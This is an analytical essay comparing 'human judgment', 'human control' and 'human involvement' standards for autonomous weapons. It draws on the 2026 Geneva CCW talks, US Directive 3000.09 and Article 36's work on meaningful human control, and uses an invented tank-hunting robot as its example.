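# Do "human judgment", "human control" and "human involvement" standards permit different autonomous weapons?

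## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and what it means for a standard to bar one

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Governments that discuss such weapons generally hold that people must keep some part in their use, but they describe that part in different words. The United States requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of "human judgment" over the use of force. Many states and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, refer to "human control". Britain and Denmark have written of "human involvement".

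Diplomats have argued over these words in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that bans or limits particular arms, such as blinding lasers. The convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) discusses the subject under the name lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. The choice of words matters a great deal if one of them bars a weapon that another permits. It still matters, but less, if they all permit the same weapons and differ only over where, when and under whose supervision soldiers may use them. Working out which is true requires some knowledge of how the weapons work and of the law that all sides say they are applying.

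### From activation to engagement

An invented weapon, simpler than most real ones, shows the steps. A crew brings a small tracked robot with a single anti-tank missile to the edge of a valley. They load a map that confines it to a square two kilometres on a side, set a limit of two hours, and switch it on, which is activation. The robot searches the square with a heat camera and a microphone. Its software compares each reading with a stored description of a battle tank, and when the match is close enough the robot fires, which is the engagement. If nothing matches within two hours, it shuts down for good. It carries no radio, because an enemy could jam or trace one, so nobody can call it back once the crew has driven off.

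The stored description is called the target profile, which is the set of sensor signatures that the weapon treats as a target. *Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, treats the profile as central to the problem. The people who plan such an attack do not set the specific times and places at which force will land. Sensors and algorithms carry out their decision later, by comparing incoming data with profiles that someone encoded in advance. The crew in the valley has chosen a class of object, an area and a period, but not this particular tank. A profile is only a stand-in for the thing it describes. A large tractor with a hot engine might match it, and so would a tank whose crew is trying to surrender.

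Military writers often sort weapons by where a person stands in relation to the "loop" of selecting targets and firing. A human is in the loop when a person picks each specific target. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls such weapons semi-autonomous (CNAS 2021). *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli 2026) gives the usual definitions of the other two terms. A human is on the loop when the robot can select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and out of the loop when the robot can do so without any human input or interaction. If the invented robot had a radio and a "confirm" button, its crew would be in the loop. With a "stop" button instead, the crew would be on the loop. The robot as built has no radio, so the crew is out of the loop.

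"Out of the loop" describes the robot poorly, though, because the crew supplied the map, the two hours, the profile and the choice of valley. The loop terms cover only the moments around firing, and much of the disagreement over judgment, control and involvement is about how far those earlier choices count. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon does not resolve that disagreement either. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the predominant view is that autonomous weapons are those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human input at the time. On that view, the robot is an autonomous weapon with or without the stop button.

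### The law on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, has no treaty on autonomous weapons. It has general rules on attacks, and the advocates of every standard present their chosen word as a way of keeping those rules. The rules bind states and people, and no machine can owe a legal duty. *Rolling text* (2025), the GGE's working draft of December that year, records provisional agreement on this last point.

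Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The robot's profile bears on distinction because it separates tanks from most other things, but it contains nothing about proportionality. If a tank stops beside a clinic, the robot gets the same readings from the tank and fires. Somebody therefore has to judge proportionality in advance, for the whole square and the full two hours.

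The third duty is to take precautions in attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military, and to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. How this last duty applies to a weapon that nobody can recall is one of the hardest questions in the debate. In the final week of the Geneva talks (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), the British delegation read Article 57 as requiring judgments about expected effects and anticipated advantage, which armed forces then implement through measures of control. Singapore added that the standard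 is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction.

Legal review comes earlier, before any war. Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A state cannot lawfully use a weapon that is prohibited in all circumstances, but it may field one that is prohibited only in some, with instructions that limit its use. The rest of the analysis depends on this distinction. Several important military powers, including the United States, Israel and Türkiye, have not joined the protocol, although many of its rules on attacks bind them as customary law.

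Few weapons are unlawful in all circumstances. Older rules prohibit weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, and those that are inherently indiscriminate because nobody can aim them at a military objective or limit their effects. In resolution 80/57, the United Nations General Assembly reaffirmed that forces must not use any weapon, autonomous ones included, "that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law". A weapon with even one lawful use passes this test, so the test excludes little. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* concludes that distinction will limit how, when and where forces may use autonomous weapons, but cannot support a blanket ban on any that exist now or will soon.

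That conclusion covers only one rule and the weapons of the near future, so it narrows the question but does not settle it. If "judgment", "control" and "involvement" each meant only obeying IHL, they would all bar the same few weapons that IHL already bars. They can bar different weapons only if at least one of them requires something that IHL does not.

### The Geneva characterization of September 2026

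On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted by consensus the report of its 2024 to 2026 sessions, which UNODA (2026), the United Nations disarmament office, lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The non-binding report contains "a set of elements of an instrument", or building blocks for a possible future agreement. Paragraph 25 describes the subject of these elements, in what the negotiators called a "characterization" to avoid the word "definition".

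The opening of the paragraph describes such a system as at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Under subparagraph (a), a system still counts when people have set the potential targets or their characteristics in advance, but not when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. Subparagraph (b) deals with effects, and in the December draft it kept a system within the characterization even if forces could use it only to injure people or destroy objects on a given occasion. Subparagraph (c) allows for later changes.

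Before the adoption, the Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read into the record how the group had understood this text. According to the United Nations transcript of the session, the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, so neither a system's intended purpose nor its primary function decides whether it counts. The group had considered proposals to include such criteria and had not adopted them. A state therefore cannot exclude the tank-hunting robot by pointing out that its designers meant it to destroy vehicles, because the missile is capable of killing the people inside.

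The Chair also said that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A system that is given a category or class of targets, and determines which objects within it to engage, still falls within the characterization. Three days earlier, in the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Norway had given the examples of one enemy vehicle with a known licence plate as a specific target and a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a given road as a specific group. On Norway's reading, three enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield are not a group, even if the attackers have singled out each of them. The robot in the valley falls within the characterization because "any battle tank in this square" is a class. It would fall outside the characterization if the crew had watched six tanks halt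 in the valley and sent it against those six.

Delegations disagreed over whether choosing the target should be enough for this exclusion. In the United Nations transcript of 31 August, Ireland called the sentence a loophole because the operator's original assessment degrades the longer a system operates and the further it travels. It backed a Brazilian proposal to tie the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack as well. Israel answered that who determines the target is essential and the exact moment when force follows is secondary. China pointed out that since the First World War some weapons have waited passively for their targets, so no operator could know the moment of engagement beforehand, and that nobody calls those weapons autonomous. Singapore thought one could anticipate the circumstances of an attack but never determine them. The Chair's recorded understandings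 do not cover time or place.

Paragraph 25 is awkward because it combines a weapon's capability with the choice of a specific target, which can change from one attack to the next. On the face of it, the same robot is a lethal autonomous weapon system when its crew sends it after any tank in the valley, but not when they send it after six tanks they have seen. New Zealand's delegation wanted states to read the exclusion narrowly and not to infer that such uses escape other safeguards. That seems sensible, since the rules on attacks apply to every weapon whatever its label. Paragraph 25 therefore doesn't determine whether a weapon or its use is lawful.

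The international lawyer Aurel Sari raises a different objection in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the blog EJIL: Talk!. He calls the formula a mixed success and focuses on the terms "operating together" and "capable". Earlier drafts spoke of "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment that helps a weapon but isn't necessary to it. His example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, which can fire without it. The Chair held that the new words convey the same meaning. Sari doubts this, because modern forces increasingly link sensors, analytical software and launchers in networks where any node may find a target, another may confirm it and a third may strike. These roles shift from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance which combination is the weapon. The word "capable" adds a further problem, because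 a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could send data to one, and might then be subject to the duty of legal review.

Sari allows that such breadth need not be a flaw. His point about networks still matters in practice, because changing one component of a system can change whether a standard excludes it. One therefore has to specify the system first, down to whether it has a radio link and which sensors supply its data.

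The elements were a compromise, and some of their supporters were disappointed. Austria told a later preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch nonetheless judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate one. The legal news service Jurist reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a treaty mandate under the consensus rule, and that the conference instead gave the GGE 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide whether to make it binding only after it has been drafted.

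### A test for real differences

A standard bars a weapon if no realistic use of the weapon could meet the standard. It restricts use if it allows the weapon but limits its targets, place, duration or supervision. Two standards permit different weapons only if one bars a weapon that the other allows. Otherwise, they differ at most in the uses they restrict.

Many of the negotiators already think along these lines. In the United Nations transcript of 3 September, Switzerland asked whether the draft kept its "two-tier approach", with clear prohibitions on certain systems and regulation of the rest. In the same week, the ICRC described a layered response that first rules out the systems over which people would find it hardest to exercise control and judgment, then limits the others. The group drafted both tiers mostly as rules about use. The December draft also had a paragraph telling states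 to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that nobody could use lawfully, but the Chair removed it on 3 September after some delegations objected to "shall" as treaty language. In this test, therefore, a standard bars a system if it bans all use of it, even if it doesn't ban owning it.

The word "realistic" matters because almost any weapon has some harmless use, if only against an abandoned tank in an empty desert. If such uses counted, a standard would bar almost no weapon. Legal reviewers face the same problem. Singapore's delegation, citing the ICRC's commentaries on the Geneva Conventions, gave the usual answer, which is to assess a weapon by its normal, intended or expected use in combat. If no army would buy a weapon for the only use that meets a standard, the standard bars that weapon.

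Two simple rules that avoid the three contested words can be applied to the robot in the valley. The first requires a commander, before activation, to have good grounds to expect that whatever matches the profile in that square during those two hours will be a lawful target, and that civilian harm will stay within the limits of proportionality. This rule restricts how the weapon is used but does not bar the weapon itself. A careful commander can meet it in a valley that civilians have left, with an armoured battle under way. Beside a busy road at harvest time, with tractors about, the commander cannot meet it and would have to shrink the square, shorten the period or not use the robot.

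Now suppose the second rule is that somebody must be able to stop the weapon at any moment until it fires. The robot has no radio, so this rule bars it, however empty the valley and however short the period. The two rules therefore permit different weapons. The difference is narrow, though, because the robot would also satisfy the second rule if it had a working radio link and a stop command, at least where the link holds.

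A government that requires human control might say that the robot is unacceptable for that reason. If by "control" it means the power to act on the weapon while it runs, the requirement itself excludes the robot. If it accepts that people can also control a weapon through limits they set beforehand, the requirement permits the robot, and any bar must come from a separate rule. A rule requiring a stop command, for example, would exclude the same robots if a government wrote it under "judgment" or "involvement" instead, so its effect is not evidence that the three standards differ.

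Real texts often mix the two. The December draft's measures for ensuring "human judgement and control" included states making sure that LAWS "can be deactivated in a timely manner", have a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism, or both. The robot's two-hour shutdown is a self-deactivation mechanism, so even this attached rule would not bar it. The ICRC wanted the measures to limit autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, which are objects that are military in themselves, such as tanks or military radars. It argued that a civilian object in military use may have become civilian again by the time the weapon strikes. The robot also meets that rule. But if it were given a target profile of ordinary trucks, which are military only while an army is using them, that use would be unacceptable under the ICRC's rule, however well the commander had judged the situation or controlled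 the effects. Article 36 proposes a prohibition on using autonomous weapons to target people, which would bar a version of the robot built solely to recognise human bodies, whichever of the three words the standard used.

A disagreement about how strictly to read a standard can also be mistaken for one about which word to use. Each of the three words has a strict reading and a lenient one, the most and the least demanding that its wording and its users' statements support. A strict reading of "control" bars the robot without a radio and a lenient reading of "judgment" permits it, so someone comparing the two might conclude that "control" is the more demanding word. But if a strict reading of "judgment" also bars the robot, and a lenient reading of "control" also permits it, the disagreement is about strictness, and replacing one word with the other would not resolve it.

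## Human judgment: what the United States requires

The American standard comes from Directive 3000.09, an internal order of the US Department of Defense. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The department replaced it in January 2023 with a revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). The directive is policy, not law, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and it creates no obligation towards other states.

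The 2023 revision changed little. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of emerging capabilities, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Another Breaking Defense article noted that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but found no major new limits on development. The central definition changed in wording but not in meaning. The 2012 version described a weapon that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists). The current version drops the word "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person.

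A larger change may be coming. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on artificial intelligence in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. In June Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would offset the risks if a hurried revision compressed testing or curtailed the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 wording is still the best evidence of what the United States requires.

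### Judgment over force, not manual control

The United States requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment covers whether to attack at all, with which weapon, where and for how long. The phrase does not require anyone to steer the weapon or approve each shot.

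The United States gave its reasons in a working paper on human-machine interaction, submitted to the GGE in August 2018. The paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon, every kind of warfare or every function within one weapon. Computers perform some of those functions better than people do. The paper also distinguishes judgment from control. For example, an operator might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise almost no judgment if he just presses a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike. The United States is mainly concerned that the weapon carry out its commander's intentions, and automation may achieve this better than manual control.

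The tank-hunting robot shows why this approach is appealing. A crew that has watched the valley all morning, knows that the farmers have left and sets the robot's limits accordingly has thought harder about the use of force than an operator who has two seconds to look at a blurred picture and press "confirm". Yet under the loop terms, the operator's arrangement would count as the more human one.

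But the 2018 example supports only half of the American position, because it shows that the power to approve or stop a strike does not guarantee judgment, but not that judgment is enough without that power. The crew may judge well at noon and learn at one o'clock that refugees have entered the valley, but they can't act on that information if the robot has no radio. The United States answered this problem only in 2026, and its answer depends on feasibility.

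American officials sometimes make the policy sound stricter than it is. In June 2026 a defence official told the news outlet NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). But the directive allows for weapons that leave people out of the loop, and explains how to get one approved.

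### The three categories

The Department of Defense classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time its shot and home in by itself. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators are on the loop, meaning that they monitor it and can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

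A "specific target group" can be a particular formation but not a type of target, as in the Geneva Chair's recorded understanding. Under both texts, the robot is therefore autonomous when its crew sends it to attack any tank in the square.

Intention can decide a weapon's category in the American scheme but does not count under the Geneva characterization. Homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch qualify as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures to maximise the chance that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view. The category therefore depends on those procedures, not on the missile's electronics. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, but the armed forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". An army could field the tank-hunting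 robot as semi-autonomous by ordering crews to launch it only at tanks they have already seen. The most demanding part of the directive would then not apply to the robot, although a crew under pressure could ignore the order.

### Limits, tests and approval

Weapons in all three categories must complete their engagements within a period and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If they can't, they must either end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The robot's map and two-hour limit are a simple way to meet this rule. The directive sets no maximum in hours or square kilometres.

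Testers have to establish that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. They must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. If the software changes after the first round of operational testing, they must test it again to check that the changes haven't degraded safety features. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and follow clear procedures to switch its functions on and off. Lawyers review every such weapon for consistency with domestic and international law.

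Autonomous weapons then face a senior review unless they fall within an exemption. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development. A second approval is required before the forces can field it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. At the first stage, the officials check that the design allows for appropriate judgment, keeps to the commander's limits and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. At the second, they require tests that demonstrate, for example, that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct bad behaviour that appears in service. An approved weapon must repeat the whole review if its algorithms, mission, setting or set of targets change substantially.

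Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their users intend them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, which is how most automatic air defence escapes the review;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
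- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

Both exemptions for defence cover only attacks on equipment ("materiel"). An autonomous weapon that attacks people with lethal force therefore always needs senior approval, which the reviewers are free to give. Exempt weapons do not need the senior review, but they must still follow the design rules and undergo testing and legal review. The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions or cyber capabilities.

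The deputy secretary may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Here too, the waiver covers only the review and its checks. The general duties on design and testing are in other parts of the text, which the waiver clause does not mention. The AGORA database of AI laws lists a provision on notifying Congress of such waivers, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

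The robot in the valley would need both approvals because it is autonomous, nobody supervises it, and it seeks out targets instead of defending. Approval would depend mainly on the tests of its target profile, especially how often it mistook a tractor for a tank.

### What Washington proposed in Geneva in 2026

The directive governs only American forces. In an international text, the United States has sought wording that keeps "human control" from becoming a separate legal requirement. Varella (2026), who follows the talks for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the United States proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care" at the GGE's March 2026 session. Many delegations objected that the phrase was too weak to protect civilians or uphold the law.

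They had a point, as the Pentagon's own directive helps show. Good faith and care describe how a person behaves. A commander could act with both and still launch a weapon that drifts out of its area, if he had honest reasons to trust it. Under the directive, designers must also build the weapon to stay within the commander's limits. The March phrase alone would therefore have set a lower standard for other countries' weapons than the Pentagon sets for its own.

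By September the United States had added to its position. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan's delegate recalled a US proposal from that morning under which humans would give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon. The United States was evidently willing to accept the word "control" if it covered limits set in advance.

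The US delegation spoke again that afternoon and named three measures that it considers "always necessary" under the IHL rules on attacks. Forces must use the weapon within a responsible chain of command, through which people apply those rules. They must assess the effects they expect, including civilian deaths and damage to civilian objects. They must also take measures that limit civilian harm, such as restricting the operation's scale, duration and area, or adjusting its timing and the types of target. The delegation wanted firmer language on this last measure than the Chair's draft, which referred to people who "can" limit a weapon's effects. It said that the ability is not enough, because the law requires people to limit the effects as necessary.

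Feasibility affects only how thoroughly forces must carry out these three measures. An officer with a day to plan must make a fuller assessment than one with a minute, but both must make one. Feasibility matters much more for the remaining measures. The United States proposed that forces should redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise monitor the weapon and intervene, "to the extent feasible" and as the rules on attacks require. Borrowing from the CCW's amended protocol on mines, it also proposed that forces should neutralise or switch off the weapon, where feasible, once it no longer serves its military purpose. The US delegation said that such measures are sometimes not feasible. Other delegations wanted people to remain able to act on their judgments for as long as the system operates.

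The robot's crew must therefore answer to a commander, think through what the missile may do in that valley during those two hours, and set the map, timer and profile accordingly. The crew does not need a radio link if the enemy would jam or trace it, but leaving the radio out is much harder to justify if the enemy can do neither.

### Does "appropriate" set a floor?

Critics of the American wording can say that "appropriate" sets no minimum. If the right level of judgment depends on the situation, a government can always claim that its situation called for very little. According to the United Nations transcript, Sri Lanka's delegation warned in September about context-dependent standards in general, saying that militaries could invoke operational context to lower the threshold. NOTUS reported that the Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate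 levels of human judgment", but that it did not describe what such judgment would look like. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (Kelly, 2026), a separate bill from Senator Mark Kelly, would write requirements for human judgment into statute.

The objection also applies to other US requirements. The limits on time and area must match the commander's intentions, so a commander who intends a month-long hunt across a province can have a weapon that does that. Tests must give "sufficient" confidence, and minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's aims. The people who want the weapon belong to the organisation that decides what is sufficient or acceptable.

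Defenders of the directive can answer that the duties accompanying the phrase set a minimum standard. When Horowitz presented the revision, Breaking Defense quoted him as saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and instead lays out requirements. Those requirements can still exclude a weapon. A version of the robot with no map or timer, which roams until it finds something to shoot, would fail because no commander can confine it to a place or a period and it neither stops nor asks for operator input. A version with a map and a timer would also fail if it recognised tanks so erratically that its results on one test range didn't predict its results on the next, since testers could never gain confidence that it would work as anticipated. A third version might perform well but give its crew no way of knowing what it will treat as a target. The rules on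 interfaces and training would exclude it because the crew would have nothing on which to base a judgment.

This reply refutes the claim that the American standard is empty. At a minimum, the directive requires that people can know beforehand what the weapon will do and hold it to limits. It does not require that the limits be narrow or that anyone be watching when the weapon fires, so it will not satisfy someone who thinks a human being should be present at the decision to kill.

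It is hard to tell from outside whether the reviewers enforce the minimum requirement. No refusal appears to be publicly known. Reviewers may have approved everything put before them, or programme managers may have dropped doubtful projects before seeking approval. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process or would do so, but their silence is weak evidence either way.

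There is better evidence on the duties that concern AI. The directive requires weapons with AI to follow the department's ethical principles, which call for well-defined uses and for testing throughout a system's life. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog, which said that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included target recognition, the function that determines whether the robot fires at a tractor. The rules may also loosen. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a January 2026 order that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, and says this implies that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.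 The directive therefore sets a minimum standard, but its effect depends on how officials apply it and how the department next revises it.

### The strict and the lenient reading

On a strict reading, the judgment must concern the particular attack. The commander must assess the effects expected in the area and period of the attack, using information recent enough to rely on, and must set limits tight enough for the assessment to remain sound until the weapon fires. The weapon must have been tested in comparable conditions, and the forces using it must provide monitoring and a stop command where feasible. This reading bars weapons that nobody can confine or predict, and it restricts the use of all others.

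There is little basis for reading "judgment" to require that a person be able to stop every autonomous weapon during every attack. The department's ethical principles call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways. The White House memorandum requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". Both passages sound close to the human control that American diplomats resist in Geneva, but neither says that a person must be able to stop each weapon during each attack. A weapon that deactivates itself might satisfy the first, and withdrawing or reprogramming a faulty model might satisfy the second. The directive also treats operator-supervised weapons as only one kind of autonomous weapon, which would make no sense if all of them needed an operator able to intervene. The September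 statement on feasibility further weakens the case for a universal stop command.

The lenient reading requires only good faith and care. The people who designed the weapon, wrote its target profile and approved it for service may then exercise most of the judgment, while the commander may have only to decide whether to launch it within limits he accepts. This reading still bars a robot that roams without limits and one whose behavior no test can establish. Few armies would want either, and IHL's older ban on weapons that nobody can direct at a military objective would probably cover both.

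Heather Roff, who helped develop the rival phrase "meaningful human control", thinks it means essentially the same thing as the American wording. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, she argues that both concern the processes and rules by which people authorise force and delegate tasks, and that neither ever required physical control of a weapon in flight. She thinks the real dispute is over how much a commander may delegate.

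Neither of the two American readings bars the tank-hunting robot merely because it has no radio. The strict reading would require the crew to fit a radio wherever one would work, and would keep the robot out of the valley if nobody could say who might enter it during the next two hours. The lenient reading would let a commander send the robot across a whole province for a month, provided he honestly expected it to find only tanks and to keep civilian harm within legal limits.

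## Human control: of the weapon, of the attack or of its effects

Advocates of human control have meant control of the machine, of the attack and of its effects, often without saying which. Many people who prefer the word "control" to "judgment" expect it to rule out using the tank-hunting robot in the valley, since nobody seems to be in control of a machine they can't reach. The robot's crew can't act on the machine once they have driven off, but they did decide on the attack and choose the square, the two hours and the kind of target. If the valley really holds nothing but enemy tanks, they also control the effects, because the missile has nothing else to hit.

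### The origin of "meaningful human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy. In March of that year, a minister had told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed principles such as distinction and proportionality. Article 36 welcomed the minister's promise but thought it needed much more detail. If setting a few parameters of a weapon's mission were enough, every weapon would be under human control, because somebody always sets them.

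The group therefore asked for meaningful control over "individual attacks", with three conditions. Planners and operators need adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's effects and why any specific object has been identified as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome. The conditions don't require anyone to be able to stop the weapon. The requirement for information about specific objects would be harder for the robot to meet, because its crew never learns which tank it has selected.

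Article 36 did not make that demand of weapons already in service. Its 2013 memorandum for diplomats, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, describes artillery shells that search an area for hot engines and strike the first match. Once such a shell is fired, the commander can no longer choose what it hits in that area. The group located human control in the programmed target profile, the size and position of the search area, and the short time the shell operates. With a small fixed area and a short window, it argued, a commander should know what else is at risk and be able to apply the law "and if necessary, suspend or cancel an attack". It did not explain how a commander would cancel a shell in flight. From the beginning, the idea of control combined limits set in advance with the power to call off an attack, and nobody had worked out which was essential.

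Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* notes that critics often find the phrase "meaningful human control" vague and impractical. Article 36 (2016) answered that states would still have to settle what form of control is necessary if the word were "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient". That is a fair defence of the adjective, but people also disagree about what humans are supposed to control. DiNapoli, an American officer who wants the Pentagon to adopt the phrase, applies it to artificial intelligence, whereas Article 36 applied it to attacks.

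### Why the attack

Article 36 had a legal reason for its choice. The rules of IHL apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which implies that a person judges each attack. The rules do not specify how large an attack may be. One attack can involve several shots at several targets, so a commander whose weapon can search for targets for a month might treat all its strikes as a single attack and judge them once, by their broad expected results. Many of those strikes might be unlawful if judged separately. Article 36 feared that autonomy would broaden the meaning of "attack" in this way, and it argued that a general duty to obey the law could not prevent this, because the broader meaning would change what the law requires.

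*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 paper by Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes, draws two conclusions: a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a human order, and the person who judges the attack must be at the tactical level, close to the fighting. A general who approves a campaign therefore does not control the attacks within it just by approving it.

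How strict both rules are depends on where one attack stops and another begins, and Roff and Moyes concede that nobody has defined this in practical terms. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by experts from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argue that an attack starts when someone activates the weapon, because from then on it endangers anything in its area that fits the target profile. This usefully places the legal duties on a person who can still act on them. But it also makes the robot's two hours a single attack, and a month-long search could be one too unless some other rule divides it.

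In September 2026, Norway's delegation said forces could divide a long search by limiting the number of engagements a weapon may carry out before someone has to authorise it again, according to the United Nations transcript. Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted the Geneva text to mention such a limit. It would matter a lot for a machine with twenty missiles but make no difference to the robot, which has one.

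### Conditions that a commander could check

Roff and Moyes list four elements of control. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that its users can find out why it did something. The user must have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the surroundings. A person must act while that information is still relevant, and it must be possible to intervene in time. People must also know that they will answer for what they do or fail to do.

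Roff and Moyes define the capacity for timely intervention loosely. The intervention may come from "another system, process, or human", and "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, so the robot's own timer could arguably qualify. They also say that where to draw the line for each element is a political choice. A government can therefore use their list to decide what to examine, but it would have to decide for itself what to forbid.

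The list is still useful because its parts affect one another. Article 36 reasoned that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer running time always mean less control. A big stretch of open sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land. But on the same piece of land, two hours of operation give more control than ten, because over a longer period people and vehicles may enter and the commander's own aims may change. A system that runs for a long time may therefore need a way to be stopped. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) turned these ideas into questions for legal reviewers, such as what the weapon can report back and whether a commander can deactivate it or change its settings after activation. A weapon with a broad target profile might need a smaller area and a shorter period than one with a narrow profile.

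A rival account starts from what soldiers already do. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, considered pilots who fire at aircraft they can see only on a screen, ships that launch missiles over the horizon and squads that storm buildings. They argued that any definition under which none of these people control their weapons is useless for identifying what is new about autonomy. They found three components common to all the cases:

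1. operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon;
2. they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful;
3. designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have proper training.

Horowitz and Scharre deliberately left out any power to recall the weapon. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics, had called for "a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack". Horowitz and Scharre replied that a thrown rock can't be called back either, and that ICRAC's standard would outlaw whole classes of weapons going back to the sling.

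This defeats a rule that every weapon must have an abort command, but it is a weaker objection to a rule that covers only weapons that search for targets. Someone who throws a rock has chosen what to throw it at, and it lands a second later, whereas the robot's crew has chosen only a class of target, and the robot may fire two hours after anyone last looked at the valley. One can accept that a rock needs no recall and still think that a machine needs one once it has run long enough for its crew's information to be out of date. Article 36 proposed roughly this a year later.

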